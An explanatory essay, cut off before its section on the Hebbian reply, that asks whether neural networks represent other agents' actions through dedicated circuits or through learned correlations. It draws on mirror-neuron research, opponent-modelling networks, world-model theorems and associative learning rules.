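# Do neural networks represent other agents' actions through dedicated circuits or through correlations learned in training?

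## What it means for a network to represent another agent's action

A neural network that shares an environment with other agents, or reads about them, often has to take their actions into account. Researchers study this problem in Overcooked-AI, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn reward for delivering soup. Suppose a trained network controls one cook, and its partner picks up an onion and walks towards the pot. The best next action for the network's cook depends on that move. It could bring another ingredient, fetch a bowl or, in the more cramped kitchens, step aside to let its partner pass.

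*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses a step of this kind to check whether an agent has implicitly modelled its partner. The agent predicts the next state of the game, and a correct prediction has to include both the partner putting the onion in the pot and the resulting rise in the pot's onion count. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied differences between partners that take longer to detect, namely how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve soup. The network could not observe these speeds directly, but it could decide which of the two jobs the partner worked on.

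A network's own action is one that it performs. An observed action is another agent's action that the network sees, reads about or infers. Partner modelling means holding information about another agent's abilities or likely behaviour and using it to choose one's own actions. A partner's speed is a trait rather than an action, and a network could keep track of it without representing any single move. But in both kitchen examples, the network can respond well only if something inside it varies with the partner.

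### Activations, circuits, probes and ablation

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weights, numbers that training adjusts. When an input arrives, such as the current layout of the kitchen, each unit computes a number called its activation. The weights normally stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. The agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues are recurrent networks, in which some activations, called the hidden state, carry over from one moment to the next and serve as a memory. The network computes each new hidden state from the previous one and the current observation, h(t) = f(h(t−1), o(t)). Anything such an agent retains about its partner from earlier in the game must therefore be in the hidden state, which in this experiment was 128 numbers.

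A representation is a pattern of activations that stands for something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets two conditions, that the pattern must carry information about that thing and that the system must be able to use the information. The pattern can span many units. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that single units often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions in activation space, which are particular combinations of many units' activations. Directions that together carry some information form a subspace.

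To explain a network's behaviour, one has to follow how the network transforms and combines its representations. Researchers usually describe this process as a circuit. If the network's whole computation is drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is the part of the graph that contributes to a particular behaviour. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the term originally referred to connections between features, which are representations of individual concepts, and later also covered connections between the outputs of whole components.

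A well-studied example is the induction circuit, which Barez and colleagues describe for a small language model with two layers. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model must predict the next symbol. One component, the previous-token head, copies information about each symbol to the position after it, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. A second component, the induction head, uses that information to match the latest B to the position of C, and predicts C. This circuit appears abruptly during training, without anyone designing it, just as the model becomes much better at using patterns in its input text.

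To find out whether a network contains some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations, without changing the network itself. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. In the kitchen game, researchers would record hidden states from many episodes with partners of known speed, train the probe on some episodes and test it on the others. If it does clearly better than a probe trained on random numbers, the hidden states contain information about the partner's speed. Mon-Williams and colleagues made this comparison.

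A successful probe shows that information is available in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction as well established, but researchers have not always interpreted probes this way. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records that they had taken a successful probe as a sign of a good representation, as a sign that the information is readable, and sometimes as a sign of how the network performs its task. Activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe can also succeed by detecting a different property that correlates with the one of interest. For example, a kitchen with a fast partner will probably have delivered more soups by a given minute, so a probe might seem to find the partner's speed in a network that keeps only a count of soups.

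Evidence that a network uses the information it encodes comes from interventions. The two common ones are ablation, which removes or silences part of the network to see which behaviour suffers, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Suppose an experimenter silences the directions from which a probe can read the partner's speed, and the agent then assigns jobs badly but still finds its way around the kitchen. That would be fairly good evidence that job assignment depends on the silenced information. But setting a component's output to zero can push the network into a state far from any it reached in training, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns, and the damage may then have little to do with what the component normally does. Even if behaviour survives, the network may have been using the information, because networks often have redundant pathways that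 can take over.

### Mirror neurons

Much of the argument about how networks represent other agents comes from neurophysiology. In October 1992, researchers published the first description of cells that fired both when a monkey grasped a piece of food and when it watched an experimenter do the same. The cells were in area F5 of the macaque premotor cortex, a region involved in planning movement, and were named mirror neurons a few years later.

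Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues recount in *Mirror neurons 30 years later* that the original definition of a mirror neuron was strict. The neuron had to respond to the actions of others but not to objects, tools or non-biological movement. It had to be active when the monkey acted in the dark, to rule out a response to the sight of the monkey's own hand. Its visual and motor responses also had to be clearly related, and in about 30 per cent of the cells they matched closely, down to the type of grip. Later work relaxed all of these criteria, after recordings showed F5 mirror neurons responding to objects, to actions with tools and to moving shapes. Roughly a fifth of the F5 neurons that responded to observed hand actions did not fire at all during the monkey's own action in the dark.

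The number of neurons that count as representing another agent's action depends on the definition. In *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) recorded 433 premotor neurons that were active while macaques grasped objects. Of these, 285 were also active while the monkeys watched an experimenter grasp the objects, so they qualify as mirror neurons in the loose sense. Among the 240 with sufficient data, only 67 had a similar order of preference among four grips in both conditions.

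By analogy with mirror neurons, a mirror unit in an artificial network responds both when its own agent performs an action and when another agent performs the same action. However, units in artificial networks often respond to unrelated things. A unit could be active for both "I put an onion in the pot" and "my partner puts an onion in the pot" without any link between the two, just as it might respond to both onions and corridor walls.

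The dispute over mirror neurons is mainly about where they come from. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes two positions. One is that mirror neurons are innate, a product of evolution, usually on the assumption that they help animals understand each other. The other is that experience tunes them, because animals often see an action while performing it. Cook, Bird and colleagues (2014) argued for the second position in *Mirror neurons*, calling the process sensorimotor associative learning. Some cases do seem to require learning. Certain F5 neurons respond to the sight and sound of tearing paper, and *The body in language, the language beyond the body* points out that the monkey brain did not evolve to tear paper. That example is still compatible with an evolved readiness to form such neurons.

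Bonini and colleagues lean towards the view that genes guide development and experience then shapes it. They regard the question as open until someone records single neurons at early developmental stages, but they doubt that direct evidence will ever settle it, because relevant experience may begin before birth.

### Two meanings of "dedicated"

Some of these obstacles disappear for artificial networks, because researchers can save copies of a network throughout training, inspect every unit in each copy, and train the network again under different conditions. But the question also changes, and the two positions in the biological dispute cannot be applied unchanged.

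An animal is born with structure shaped partly by its genes. The weights of an artificial network usually start as random numbers, so there is no inherited wiring for representing other agents to compare with the effects of experience. Designers choose the architecture, the training objective and the data or environment, but as Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training resembles natural selection in favouring whatever improves performance, and it resembles learning in working through the experience of a single system.

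"Dedicated" can mean two things when applied to a network, the first being that its designers built in a part for modelling other agents. Mon-Williams and colleagues give several examples, including Machine Theory of Mind, a system by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues with specialised components explicitly trained to infer the internal states of other agents. He He and colleagues extended a game-playing network with a second network that represents the opponent's policy, or way of choosing moves. Even in these systems, the added part learns its content in training, so the label "opponent" in an architecture diagram shows what the designers intended the part to represent but doesn't guarantee that it does.

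"Dedicated" can also mean that a general-purpose network became specialised during training. The induction circuit shows that this happens for at least one kind of task, since the architecture contains only ordinary components and training gives some of them a recognisable function. Finding out whether it also happens for other agents' actions requires studying trained networks, not just their design documents.

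Confusing the two meanings of "dedicated" leads to wrong conclusions. Mon-Williams and colleagues ask whether flexible collaboration needs "explicit, dedicated mechanisms", by which they mean built-in ones. Their agents had no partner module and were trained only on the task reward. If such agents still acquire information about their partners, they don't need a built-in module to do so. Training may still have produced specialised circuits in them, or a much more diffuse representation.

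### Location, origin and use

Three questions about a network's representation of another agent's action are easy to confuse: where in the network the representation is, what caused it to form, and whether the network's behaviour depends on it.

Location covers the layers, units or subspaces that carry the information, and whether an agent's own actions and those it observes share them. The location is often less definite than it looks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits can change substantially when researchers replace the examples that define a behaviour with equivalent ones. Barez and colleagues also describe cases in which an algorithm persists during training but moves to different components.

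The origin of a representation is hard to establish from a finished network. Barez and colleagues cite Naomi Saphra's argument that researchers who analyze a network only at the end of training may be wrong about both what its structures do and how they arose. Training several networks that differ in one factor gives better evidence. The survey describes one such study, in which small networks similar to language models learned to pick up new patterns from their immediate input only if items in the training data came in bursts and included many rare classes. In the kitchen game, researchers could similarly vary what the agent experiences, or what it can gain from attending to its partner, and check whether the representation still forms.

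Whether a network uses its representation of another agent's action has to be tested with ablation and activation patching, and can't be inferred from how the representation arose. Some researchers had made this kind of inference about mirror neurons, reasoning that if they are merely learned associations, they cannot serve to understand the actions of others. *Learning to understand others' actions* rejects that inference, arguing that mirror neurons may develop through associative learning and then contribute to action understanding. On the separate question of what they contribute, *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* concludes from patient studies, brain stimulation and brain imaging that the areas containing them help with low-level processing, such as telling types of grip apart, but not with inferring intentions.

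### The three accounts

According to the dedicated-circuit account, a network represents other agents' actions through circuits specialised for that task. Designers may have built these circuits in, or training may have formed them because representing those actions improved the network's performance.

According to the associative account, the representation is a learned link between seeing an action and performing it. The link forms because the two are correlated in experience, so training that changes this correlation should also change the link.

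According to the shared-code account, a network uses the same representation for its own actions and the actions it observes, because its capacity is limited and sharing a representation uses less of it.

These accounts are not strict alternatives, because they emphasize different things. The associative account mainly concerns how the representation arises, and the link it describes could well produce overlapping activity for own and observed actions. The shared-code account predicts the same overlap but attributes it to limited capacity, so overlap alone is not enough to distinguish the two. A clean separation between own and observed actions would fit the dedicated account, but it would not show whether the architecture or the training was responsible.

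## The case for dedicated circuits

The dedicated-circuit account started as a claim about brains. Its best-known defenders are Giacomo Rizzolatti, Vittorio Gallese and Leonardo Fogassi, members of the group in Parma that discovered mirror neurons. In their view, natural selection favoured mirror neurons because they help animals understand others' actions. A monkey that recognises early that its neighbour is reaching for fruit, and not just shifting its weight, has time to compete for the fruit or keep out of the way.

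### Mirror neurons as an adaptation

The original proposal was that the brain matches observed movements directly to its own motor plans, so seeing a grasp activates the plan the observer would use for the same grasp. Because that plan is already tied to an outcome, such as holding a piece of fruit, the observer recognizes the other animal's goal as well as its movement. Bonini and colleagues, who include Gallese, now think one-to-one matching is too simple, partly because the frontal and parietal areas that contain mirror neurons have almost no direct connections with the visual areas of the superior temporal sulcus.

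Some recordings of mirror neurons fit action understanding better than a plain response to movement. In highly familiar situations, the neurons have become active when the other individual withheld an action and there was no movement to see. In other recordings, their activity predicted an action that was about to happen. But a monkey that has watched the same routine many times could have learned what usually comes next, so these responses don't favour an evolved mechanism over a learned one.

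The evolutionary argument draws partly on comparisons between species. Some cells in songbirds resemble mirror neurons because they respond both when the bird sings and when it hears song. If birds and mammals inherited this arrangement from a common ancestor, genes probably steer development towards mapping others' behaviour onto the animal's own motor system. Bonini and colleagues state this conditionally because the common inheritance is itself a hypothesis.

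A genetic variant in monkeys provides more direct evidence. Carriers lacked medial frontal neurons that respond to others' actions, although such neurons were abundant in control animals and the variant does not imply impaired associative learning. This is hard to explain if general associative learning is enough to produce such neurons. However, these were not the mirror neurons of area F5, and the variant could remove the responses indirectly, for instance by reducing a monkey's attention to its companions.

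Neurons that respond only to others come closer to dedicated machinery than mirror neurons, because mirror neurons also take part in the animal's own actions. Bonini and colleagues suggest that these other-selective cells drive self-related cells, which then select a response. They cite an experiment on the anterior cingulate cortex of rats, where some neurons respond to pain inflicted on another rat. When experimenters silenced this area with a drug, rats froze less when they saw another rat receive a foot shock. However, the drug acted on the whole area, not just on the other-selective cells. Those cells usually lie intermingled with cells for the animal's own behaviour, so any dedicated circuit here would not occupy a region of its own.

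Researchers also disagree about what mirror neurons are for. Oztop, Kawato and Arbib (2006) list imitation, action understanding, the attribution of intentions and the evolution of language among the functions others had proposed. Arbib has argued that the mirror system first evolved to give an animal visual feedback on its own actions, that this also let it understand the actions of others, and that imitation needed further evolution. An adaptation can acquire new uses, so some of these proposals are compatible, but they imply different selection pressures.

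### Mirror units in evolved networks

Researchers can evolve artificial networks under a selection pressure of their choice, whereas they cannot rerun the evolution of monkeys. Borenstein and Ruppin (2005), in *The evolutionary link between mirror neurons and imitation*, evolved simple agents that had to perform the correct one of four actions for the current state of their environment. The simulation randomly paired states with actions at the start of each agent's life, so the genome could not encode the correct actions. An agent could learn them only by watching a demonstrator, which appeared occasionally and performed the correct action.

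The genome specified each connection's starting weight and the rule and rate by which that weight changed during the agent's life. The rules were Hebbian, meaning that a connection changes according to the activity of the two units it joins. Selection favoured agents that performed well, and the model contained no explicit instruction to imitate.

The successful agents mastered the task after a few demonstrations. In many of them, certain hidden units each responded to a single action, whether the agent performed it or only saw it. These mirror units evolved without being designed. Borenstein (2006), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Populations*, describes the link between seeing an action and doing it as innate, and the associations between contexts and actions as learned. *From Imitation to Action Understanding*, a thesis based on a similar simulation, also reports units with mirror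 characteristics and argues that imitation was the original function of mirror neurons.

These simulations show that selection can produce mirror units without anyone planning them. They offer less support for the adaptation account's claims about function, because the agents had to copy what they saw. When seeing an action must lead to performing it, a unit shared by both is about the simplest way to link them. In the kitchen game, the useful response to a partner carrying an onion is often to do something else, and it isn't obvious that selection for that would produce the same units. The 2005 paper also illustrates its finding with only three hidden units from one agent and reports no test in which they were silenced. Because the connections kept changing under Hebbian rules, learning during the agent's life could also have strengthened the link between seeing and performing an action.

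### Modules for modelling other agents

In machine learning, the case for dedicated parts starts from the fact that other players learn, adapt and sometimes disguise their strategies, whereas the rules of a game stay the same and an agent can learn them once. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) argues that an agent that treats its opponent as just another part of the world may respond too slowly when the opponent adapts, because the world's own dynamics hide the change.

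The model combined a deep Q-network, which estimates the total reward to expect after each available action (its Q-value), with a second network for the opponent. In a simplified football game on a 6 × 9 grid, the main network received 15 numbers, including the positions of both players and who had the ball. The opponent network received statistics on the opponent's behaviour, including how often it had approached the agent, avoided it or stood still, its most recent action, and how often the agent had lost the ball to it.

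He and colleagues tried two ways of combining the networks. The simpler one joins their hidden activations into a single list and computes the Q-values from that. The other uses several "experts", each of which estimates Q-values from the state alone, and the opponent network decides how much weight each expert gets:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + w_K Q_K(s, a).

The basic training loss is the same as for an ordinary deep Q-network, the average of

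(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²,

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ gives later rewards less weight. Nothing in this formula mentions the opponent. The opponent network learns only because better information about the opponent makes the Q-values more accurate. As an option, He and colleagues added a second loss for predicting the opponent's current action or its type of strategy.

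The opponent switched at random between attacking and defending from one game to the next. Average reward late in training was 0.616 for the ordinary network, 0.660 for the joined version and 0.675 for the version with experts. The whole gain came from games against the attacking opponent, where the ordinary network scored 0.811 and the two new versions 0.875 and 0.870. Against the defensive opponent, all three scored about the same, with the ordinary network very slightly ahead.

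Adding training to predict the opponent's action raised the joined version's score to 0.672 but lowered the score of the version with experts to 0.664. A separate path for information about the opponent therefore helped in this game, but the added prediction training did not help consistently.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a network whose only task is to predict other agents. It has three parts. The character net turns each recording of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together to describe what sort of agent it is. The mental state net uses this description and the current episode so far to describe the agent's present state of mind. The prediction net uses both descriptions and the current state of the environment to estimate, among other things, the probability of each possible next action and the probability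 that the agent will consume particular objects.

Training adjusts all three parts together so that the predictions match what the agent goes on to do. For the next action, the loss is −log π̂(a), where π̂(a) is the probability the network gave to the action a that the agent took. The loss is small when this probability is close to 1 and grows quickly as it approaches 0. Because every episode can involve an unfamiliar agent, the network has to learn to predict an agent's behavior from a few observations. In the simplest experiment, where agents moved at random but each favored certain directions, the network's predictions were close to the mathematically optimal ones.

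This system performs no actions in the environments it watches, so its representation of others' actions cannot be linked to its own actions or share a code with them. This shows that a network can represent observed actions with circuits dedicated to that purpose. But the design guaranteed the separation, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a network that both acts and observes.

Designers still model other agents separately from the environment. One system in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pairs a learned model of the environment with an explicit model of other agents. *MetaMind* (2026) models other agents because their changing and interdependent behaviour violates assumptions behind standard models of the environment, much the same reason He and colleagues gave a decade earlier. These choices are stronger evidence that modelling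 other agents is hard than that a network needs a module for it, since Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents had none.

### The necessity argument

A more ambitious argument is that any sufficiently competent agent must contain a model of whatever its success depends on, no matter who designed it or how it was trained. If its success depends on other agents, it must model them too. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the main theorem behind this argument.

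Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an approximation of the environment's transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A representation of the present state alone would not qualify. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term is ambiguous, and people also use it for video generators and learned simulators.

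The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that do not change. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must see the full state. The agent accepts goals as instructions and chooses its actions deterministically. For every goal made of up to n successive steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and one with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent.

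The proof estimates transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how likely action a in state s is to lead to state s′. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can commit to n attempts of which at most r succeed, or to n attempts of which more than r succeed. Its first moves show which option it has chosen. When r is low, "more than r" is the better option, and as r rises a competent agent eventually switches to "at most r". An optimal agent switches near the median number of successes. If it switches when r is about 30 and n is 100, the probability is about 0.3.

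By repeating this for every combination of states and actions, one can reconstruct the transition function from the agent's choices. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The bound is 0.1 for an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.5 and goals of 101 steps. It falls to 0.01 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain an accurate model if it maintains a fixed fraction of the best possible success rate over very long goals.

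Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain a model of its environment, so a cook that merely steps aside when its partner approaches doesn't need one. Where an agent does have a model, the model's relative error can be very large for rare events, so the agent may be quite competent without having learned its partner's unusual moves.

The theorem assumes full observation and deterministic choice, which are unrealistic for most agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to cases without these assumptions. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also drops both, and requires good performance only on average over a set of test tasks rather than on every goal.

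In Nayebi's tests, an agent bets on whether some outcome will follow a given sequence of actions. Its regret is the fraction of the achievable success rate that it loses by betting badly. Suppose two moments in the kitchen game look exactly alike, but the partner has worked fast before one and slowly before the other, so the chance that soup will be ready in time is 0.9 at the first and 0.1 at the second. If the agent's memory is the same at both moments, it must bet the same way, and it will be right half the time across the two. An agent that remembered the difference would be right 90 per cent of the time. Without that memory, the agent's regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44 per cent. An agent with low regret on such bets must therefore distinguish the two histories in its memory.

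In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, a less technical account from November, Nayebi (2026) stresses that the conclusion depends on the agent's tasks. A thermostat, for example, controls temperature by simply reacting to the current reading. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep distinctions that its tasks never test.

### Do the theorems cover other agents?

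Neither proof deals with several agents. Richens and colleagues describe their tasks as navigation in a single-agent environment. They suggest that models capable of supporting social cognition could have arisen from such tasks, without social complexity as the driving force. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the adaptation account, which holds that selection favoured the machinery for its social use.

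One can nevertheless treat a partner as part of the environment and check whether the assumptions still hold. Suppose the partner's policy is fixed and its action o depends only on the current state, with probability π(o | s). He and colleagues show that the agent then faces an ordinary single-agent environment with the transition function

T(s, a, s′) = Σₒ π(o | s) T_M(s, a, o, s′),

where T_M gives the probability of the next state for a given pair of actions. If the other assumptions hold, the theorem applies to T.

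But T is a sum over the partner's possible actions, and the agent need not contain the separate terms. Suppose an onion ends up in the pot 80 per cent of the time. The partner may try 80 per cent of the time and always succeed, or always try and miss one time in five. If the next state includes only the contents of the pot, both partners produce the same T and the agent need not distinguish them. If it also includes an onion on the floor, they produce different transition functions, and a sufficiently competent agent must reflect the difference. The theorem therefore covers another agent's actions only to the extent that they affect the state.

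The original theorem doesn't cover a partner with a hidden trait, such as its speed, because the agent doesn't see the full state. Nayebi's version can include the trait as a hidden part of the environment. Partners that learn are harder to fit in. One can count everything the partner has learned as part of the state, but if the partner never forgets, earlier states become unreachable, which violates another assumption of Richens and colleagues. If the rules governing how the partner changes also change, the environment no longer has fixed rules. Designers most wanted a separate module for these cases.

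The theorem of Richens and colleagues also sets a demanding standard of competence, because its agent can pursue many different goals on request. A network trained only to maximise soup deliveries has never had to make its partner pick up an onion at most 30 times out of 100, and its skill at delivering soup does not show that it could. Richens and colleagues still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, but those agents were good at long goals on average and were tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions.

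### From a model to a circuit

Even where the theorems apply, they do not imply a dedicated circuit. Two networks could make identical choices for every history and goal, even if one has a separate module for its partner and the other spreads the same information over all its units. Richens and colleagues' method uses only the agent's choices, so it recovers the same model from both. The information must be in the activations, since the choices depend on them, but the theorems do not determine where. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem does not establish that the agent uses the model for a particular purpose, such as planning.

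Nayebi's "informational modularity" result applies to tests that fall into groups, such as bets about the partner and bets about the stove. Low overall regret limits how often the agent's memory can merge histories that it must distinguish for any one group. Despite its name, the result does not imply separate circuits, because the proof treats memory as an abstract function of the agent's history and would still hold if that memory were scrambled reversibly across all units. Nayebi also lists "modular specialization" among the regularities to expect in capable AI systems, but the proof does not support this if it means separate circuits.

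The limit on merging also depends on how often the tasks test each group of distinctions. Suppose average regret is 1 per cent and the bets are as clear-cut as the one about the soup. If half of all bets concern the partner, harmful merging can affect at most 4.5 per cent of those bets. If only a tenth do, the limit rises to 22.5 per cent, so an agent whose partner seldom matters can perform well overall while remembering little about it.

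## The case for learned correlations between seeing and doing

The theorems about competent agents concern what an agent must know about its partner, but not how it acquires that knowledge, which is the main subject of the associative account. The best-developed version of this account is associative sequence learning, which the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed in the early 2000s. Heyes argues that mirror neurons come from the same kind of learning that makes a dog salivate at the sound of a bell.

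### Associative sequence learning

Cook, Heyes and colleagues explain the process using the example of an infant pushing out its lips. Some cells in the infant's superior temporal sulcus respond to the sight of protruding lips, and some cells in its premotor and parietal cortex fire when it protrudes its own. The two groups are weakly connected, and at first the connections between matching actions are not consistently stronger than the others. When an adult imitates the infant, the infant's visual and motor cells for lip protrusion are active at about the same time. This strengthens the connection between them until the motor cells become mirror neurons, which fire when the infant merely sees an adult's lips protrude.

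The two actions usually match because of the infant's surroundings, but the learning process doesn't require them to. Infants watch their own hands, see themselves in mirrors and see adults copy them. Sounds can help too, because a smacking noise accompanies the same lip movement whether the infant makes it or sees it. Other experiences pair different actions, as when one monkey puts food down and another grasps it. The same learning produces "logically related" mirror neurons, which respond to the sight of one action and the performance of another.

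In this account, natural selection shaped the visual and motor cortex and the capacity for associative learning, but Cook and colleagues see no evidence that it acted on mirror neurons in particular. They compare mirror neurons to the area of cortex that helps literate people recognise written words. Writing is too recent for that area to have evolved for reading, so its response to words must come from learning.

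### Evidence from monkeys and infants

Cook and colleagues offer four arguments for a learned origin. One is that many mirror neurons respond to details that should not matter to a cell designed to encode goals. In the recordings they review, 64 per cent of the neurons responded more strongly to one direction of grasping, and 37.5 per cent responded differently to the left and right hands. The viewing angle affected the response in 74 per cent, and whether the action took place within the monkey's reach affected it in 53 per cent. This is good evidence against the idea that each mirror neuron encodes a general goal such as taking food. It is weaker evidence against an evolved origin, since selection could also have favoured cells that track which hand is moving and how close it is.

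Cook and colleagues also argue that associative learning could produce the observed responses, including their dependence on context. In one experiment, rats learned in a coconut-scented chamber that a tone predicted an electric shock, and then in an aniseed-scented chamber that the same tone predicted food. When they returned to the first chamber, the tone made them freeze again. Some mirror neurons also respond differently to the same grasp depending on whether a plastic cup is present. Supporters of the adaptation account conclude that these neurons encode the experimenter's intention to eat the food or to put it in the cup. Cook and colleagues suggest that the cup, like the scent, determines which of two learned associations the grasp activates. The recordings are compatible with both explanations.

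Cook and colleagues answer the objection that newborns imitate before they have had time to learn. They compared the published experiments by type of gesture and found that positive results clearly outnumbered negative ones only for sticking out the tongue. Infants also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and lively music, so this may not be imitation. In newborn monkeys, one experiment found imitation of lip smacking and tongue protrusion on day 3, but not on days 1, 7 or 14.

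Infants also get a lot of relevant experience, which Cook and colleagues call the "wealth of the stimulus". They spend much of their waking time watching their own hands. During face-to-face play, adults imitate them about once a minute, so they see an action as they do it. When an action reliably produces an effect, infants can learn the connection in a few trials. This shows that infants have the opportunity to learn matching links, but not that their mirror responses develop this way. In their 2014 review, Cook and colleagues acknowledge that sound evidence of mirror neurons in newborns would contradict their account.

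Finally, they argue that counter-mirror training, in which adults perform one action while seeing another, can abolish or reverse their mirror responses.

### Contingency

Two events can often happen together without one being any guide to the other. Theories of associative learning therefore distinguish contiguity, which means that events occur close together in time, from contingency, which is how much more likely one event is when the other is present:

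contingency = P(act | see) − P(act | not see).

Suppose we divide a toddler's afternoon into 1,000 short moments, and someone claps in front of the toddler in 100 of them. The toddler claps in 60 of those 100 moments and in 45 of the other 900. The contingency between seeing and performing a clap is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The toddler also blinks in 60 of those 100 moments and in 540 of the other 900. The contingency between seeing a clap and blinking is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0.

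Clapping and blinking each coincide with the sight of a clap exactly 60 times, so a learning process that only counts coincidences would link that sight to both actions equally strongly. Cooper, Cook and colleagues (2012), in *Associative (not Hebbian) learning and the mirror neuron system*, call such links "junk" associations and point out that the mirror system contains relatively few of them. If learning depended on coincidence alone, something else would have to keep them out, such as inborn connections between seeing and doing the same action, and that would bring back part of the genetic account. Learning that is sensitive to contingency could keep them out without inborn connections.

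### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the standard model of contingency-sensitive learning in 1972. After each trial, every cue that was present changes the strength V of its link to the response by

change in V = rate × (target − total prediction).

The target is 1 if the response occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The total prediction is the sum of the link strengths of all cues present. Learning depends on the difference between the target and the prediction, so it stops when the cues together predict the response correctly.

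Suppose a person has a link of strength 0.9 from seeing an index finger move to moving their own index finger. In counter-mirror training, they have to move their little finger whenever they see an index finger move. The target for the old link is 0, because their own index finger stays still. The target for the new link, from seeing an index finger move to moving their little finger, is 1. If the new link starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.2, and we ignore all other cues, the old link changes by 0.2 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.18 on the first trial and the new one by 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2.

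The plain Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a link whenever the seen and performed actions occur together, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a ceiling of 1, we can write each increase as rate × (1 − V). The two rules give these strengths:

| Trials completed | Old link, Rescorla–Wagner | New link, Rescorla–Wagner | Old link, Hebbian | New link, Hebbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
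| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The new link overtakes the old one on the third trial under the Rescorla–Wagner rule and on the eleventh under the Hebbian rule. Under the Hebbian rule, the old link also never weakens, so the sight of an index finger would still excite the old response as strongly as before, in competition with the new one.

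The example leaves out the background, meaning the room and everything else present whether or not there is an action to see. The background is also a cue, and including it makes the Rescorla–Wagner rule sensitive to contingency. Suppose all links start at zero, and trials in which a person sees and performs an action alternate with trials in which they do neither. After five pairings, the link from seeing to doing reaches 0.53, and it approaches 1 with more training.

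Now suppose that on the alternate trials the person performs the action without seeing it. The background alone becomes a good predictor of the action, so less error remains to strengthen the link between seeing and doing. After five pairings, the link's strength is only 0.31. The fifth pairing slightly weakens it, because the combined prediction from the sight and the background was 1.06, more than the target. With more training, the link approaches 0. In both cases, its final strength equals the contingency, which is 1 − 0 in the first and 1 − 1 in the second. The plain Hebbian rule gives 0.67 after five pairings in both.

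### Testing the rules against human data

Cooper and colleagues tested learning rules on data from a 2010 experiment by Richard Cook, Clare Press and others, in which participants learned to close their hand when they saw a hand open, and to open it when they saw a hand close. The experimenters then measured automatic imitation, which is how much faster people respond when they see the movement they have to make than when they see the opposite one. A smaller difference after training meant that the training had worked better.

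Three groups each completed 432 of these pairings. The first group did nothing else, and its remaining effect was 20.8 milliseconds. The second group also made the same movements another 432 times while seeing a hand in a neutral posture, which reduced the contingency to zero. Its remaining effect was 33.6 milliseconds. The third group also did the extra trials, but a tone and a change of colours set them apart from the pairings, and its remaining effect was 18.6 milliseconds. The number of pairings cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in all three groups.

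The model had ten units: two for the hand movement on the screen, two for the number that told the participant which movement to make, four for the context, and two for the responses. Cooper and colleagues gave it links from each seen movement to the matching response, and stronger links from the numbers to the responses. They then put simulated participants through the same training and counted how many processing steps each response took.

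With the plain Hebbian rule, the second group had a smaller remaining effect than the other two, the opposite of the human result. Cooper and colleagues also tried a "quasi-Hebbian" rule, which weakens a link when either the seen movement or the response occurs without the other. It correctly gave the second group a larger remaining effect than the first, but gave the third group about the same effect as the second. Only the Rescorla–Wagner rule reproduced the whole pattern, probably because the tone and colours, rather than the ordinary background, came to predict the responses on the extra trials. This would have left more of the error on the paired trials to strengthen the link between the seen movement and the response.

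A model with several adjustable settings can sometimes fit almost any data, so Cooper and colleagues checked which patterns each rule could produce across a wide range of learning rates and targets. Neither Hebbian rule matched the human pattern at any setting. The Rescorla–Wagner rule matched it only within a limited range of settings, so the model could have failed the test. However, its success depends on settings that nobody has measured independently in people.

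The simulation covered how training changes automatic imitation in adults, but not where the matching links come from, because those links were in the model from the start. Cooper and colleagues argue that the same kind of learning could also build these links during development, but they did not simulate this.

### The Hebbian reply

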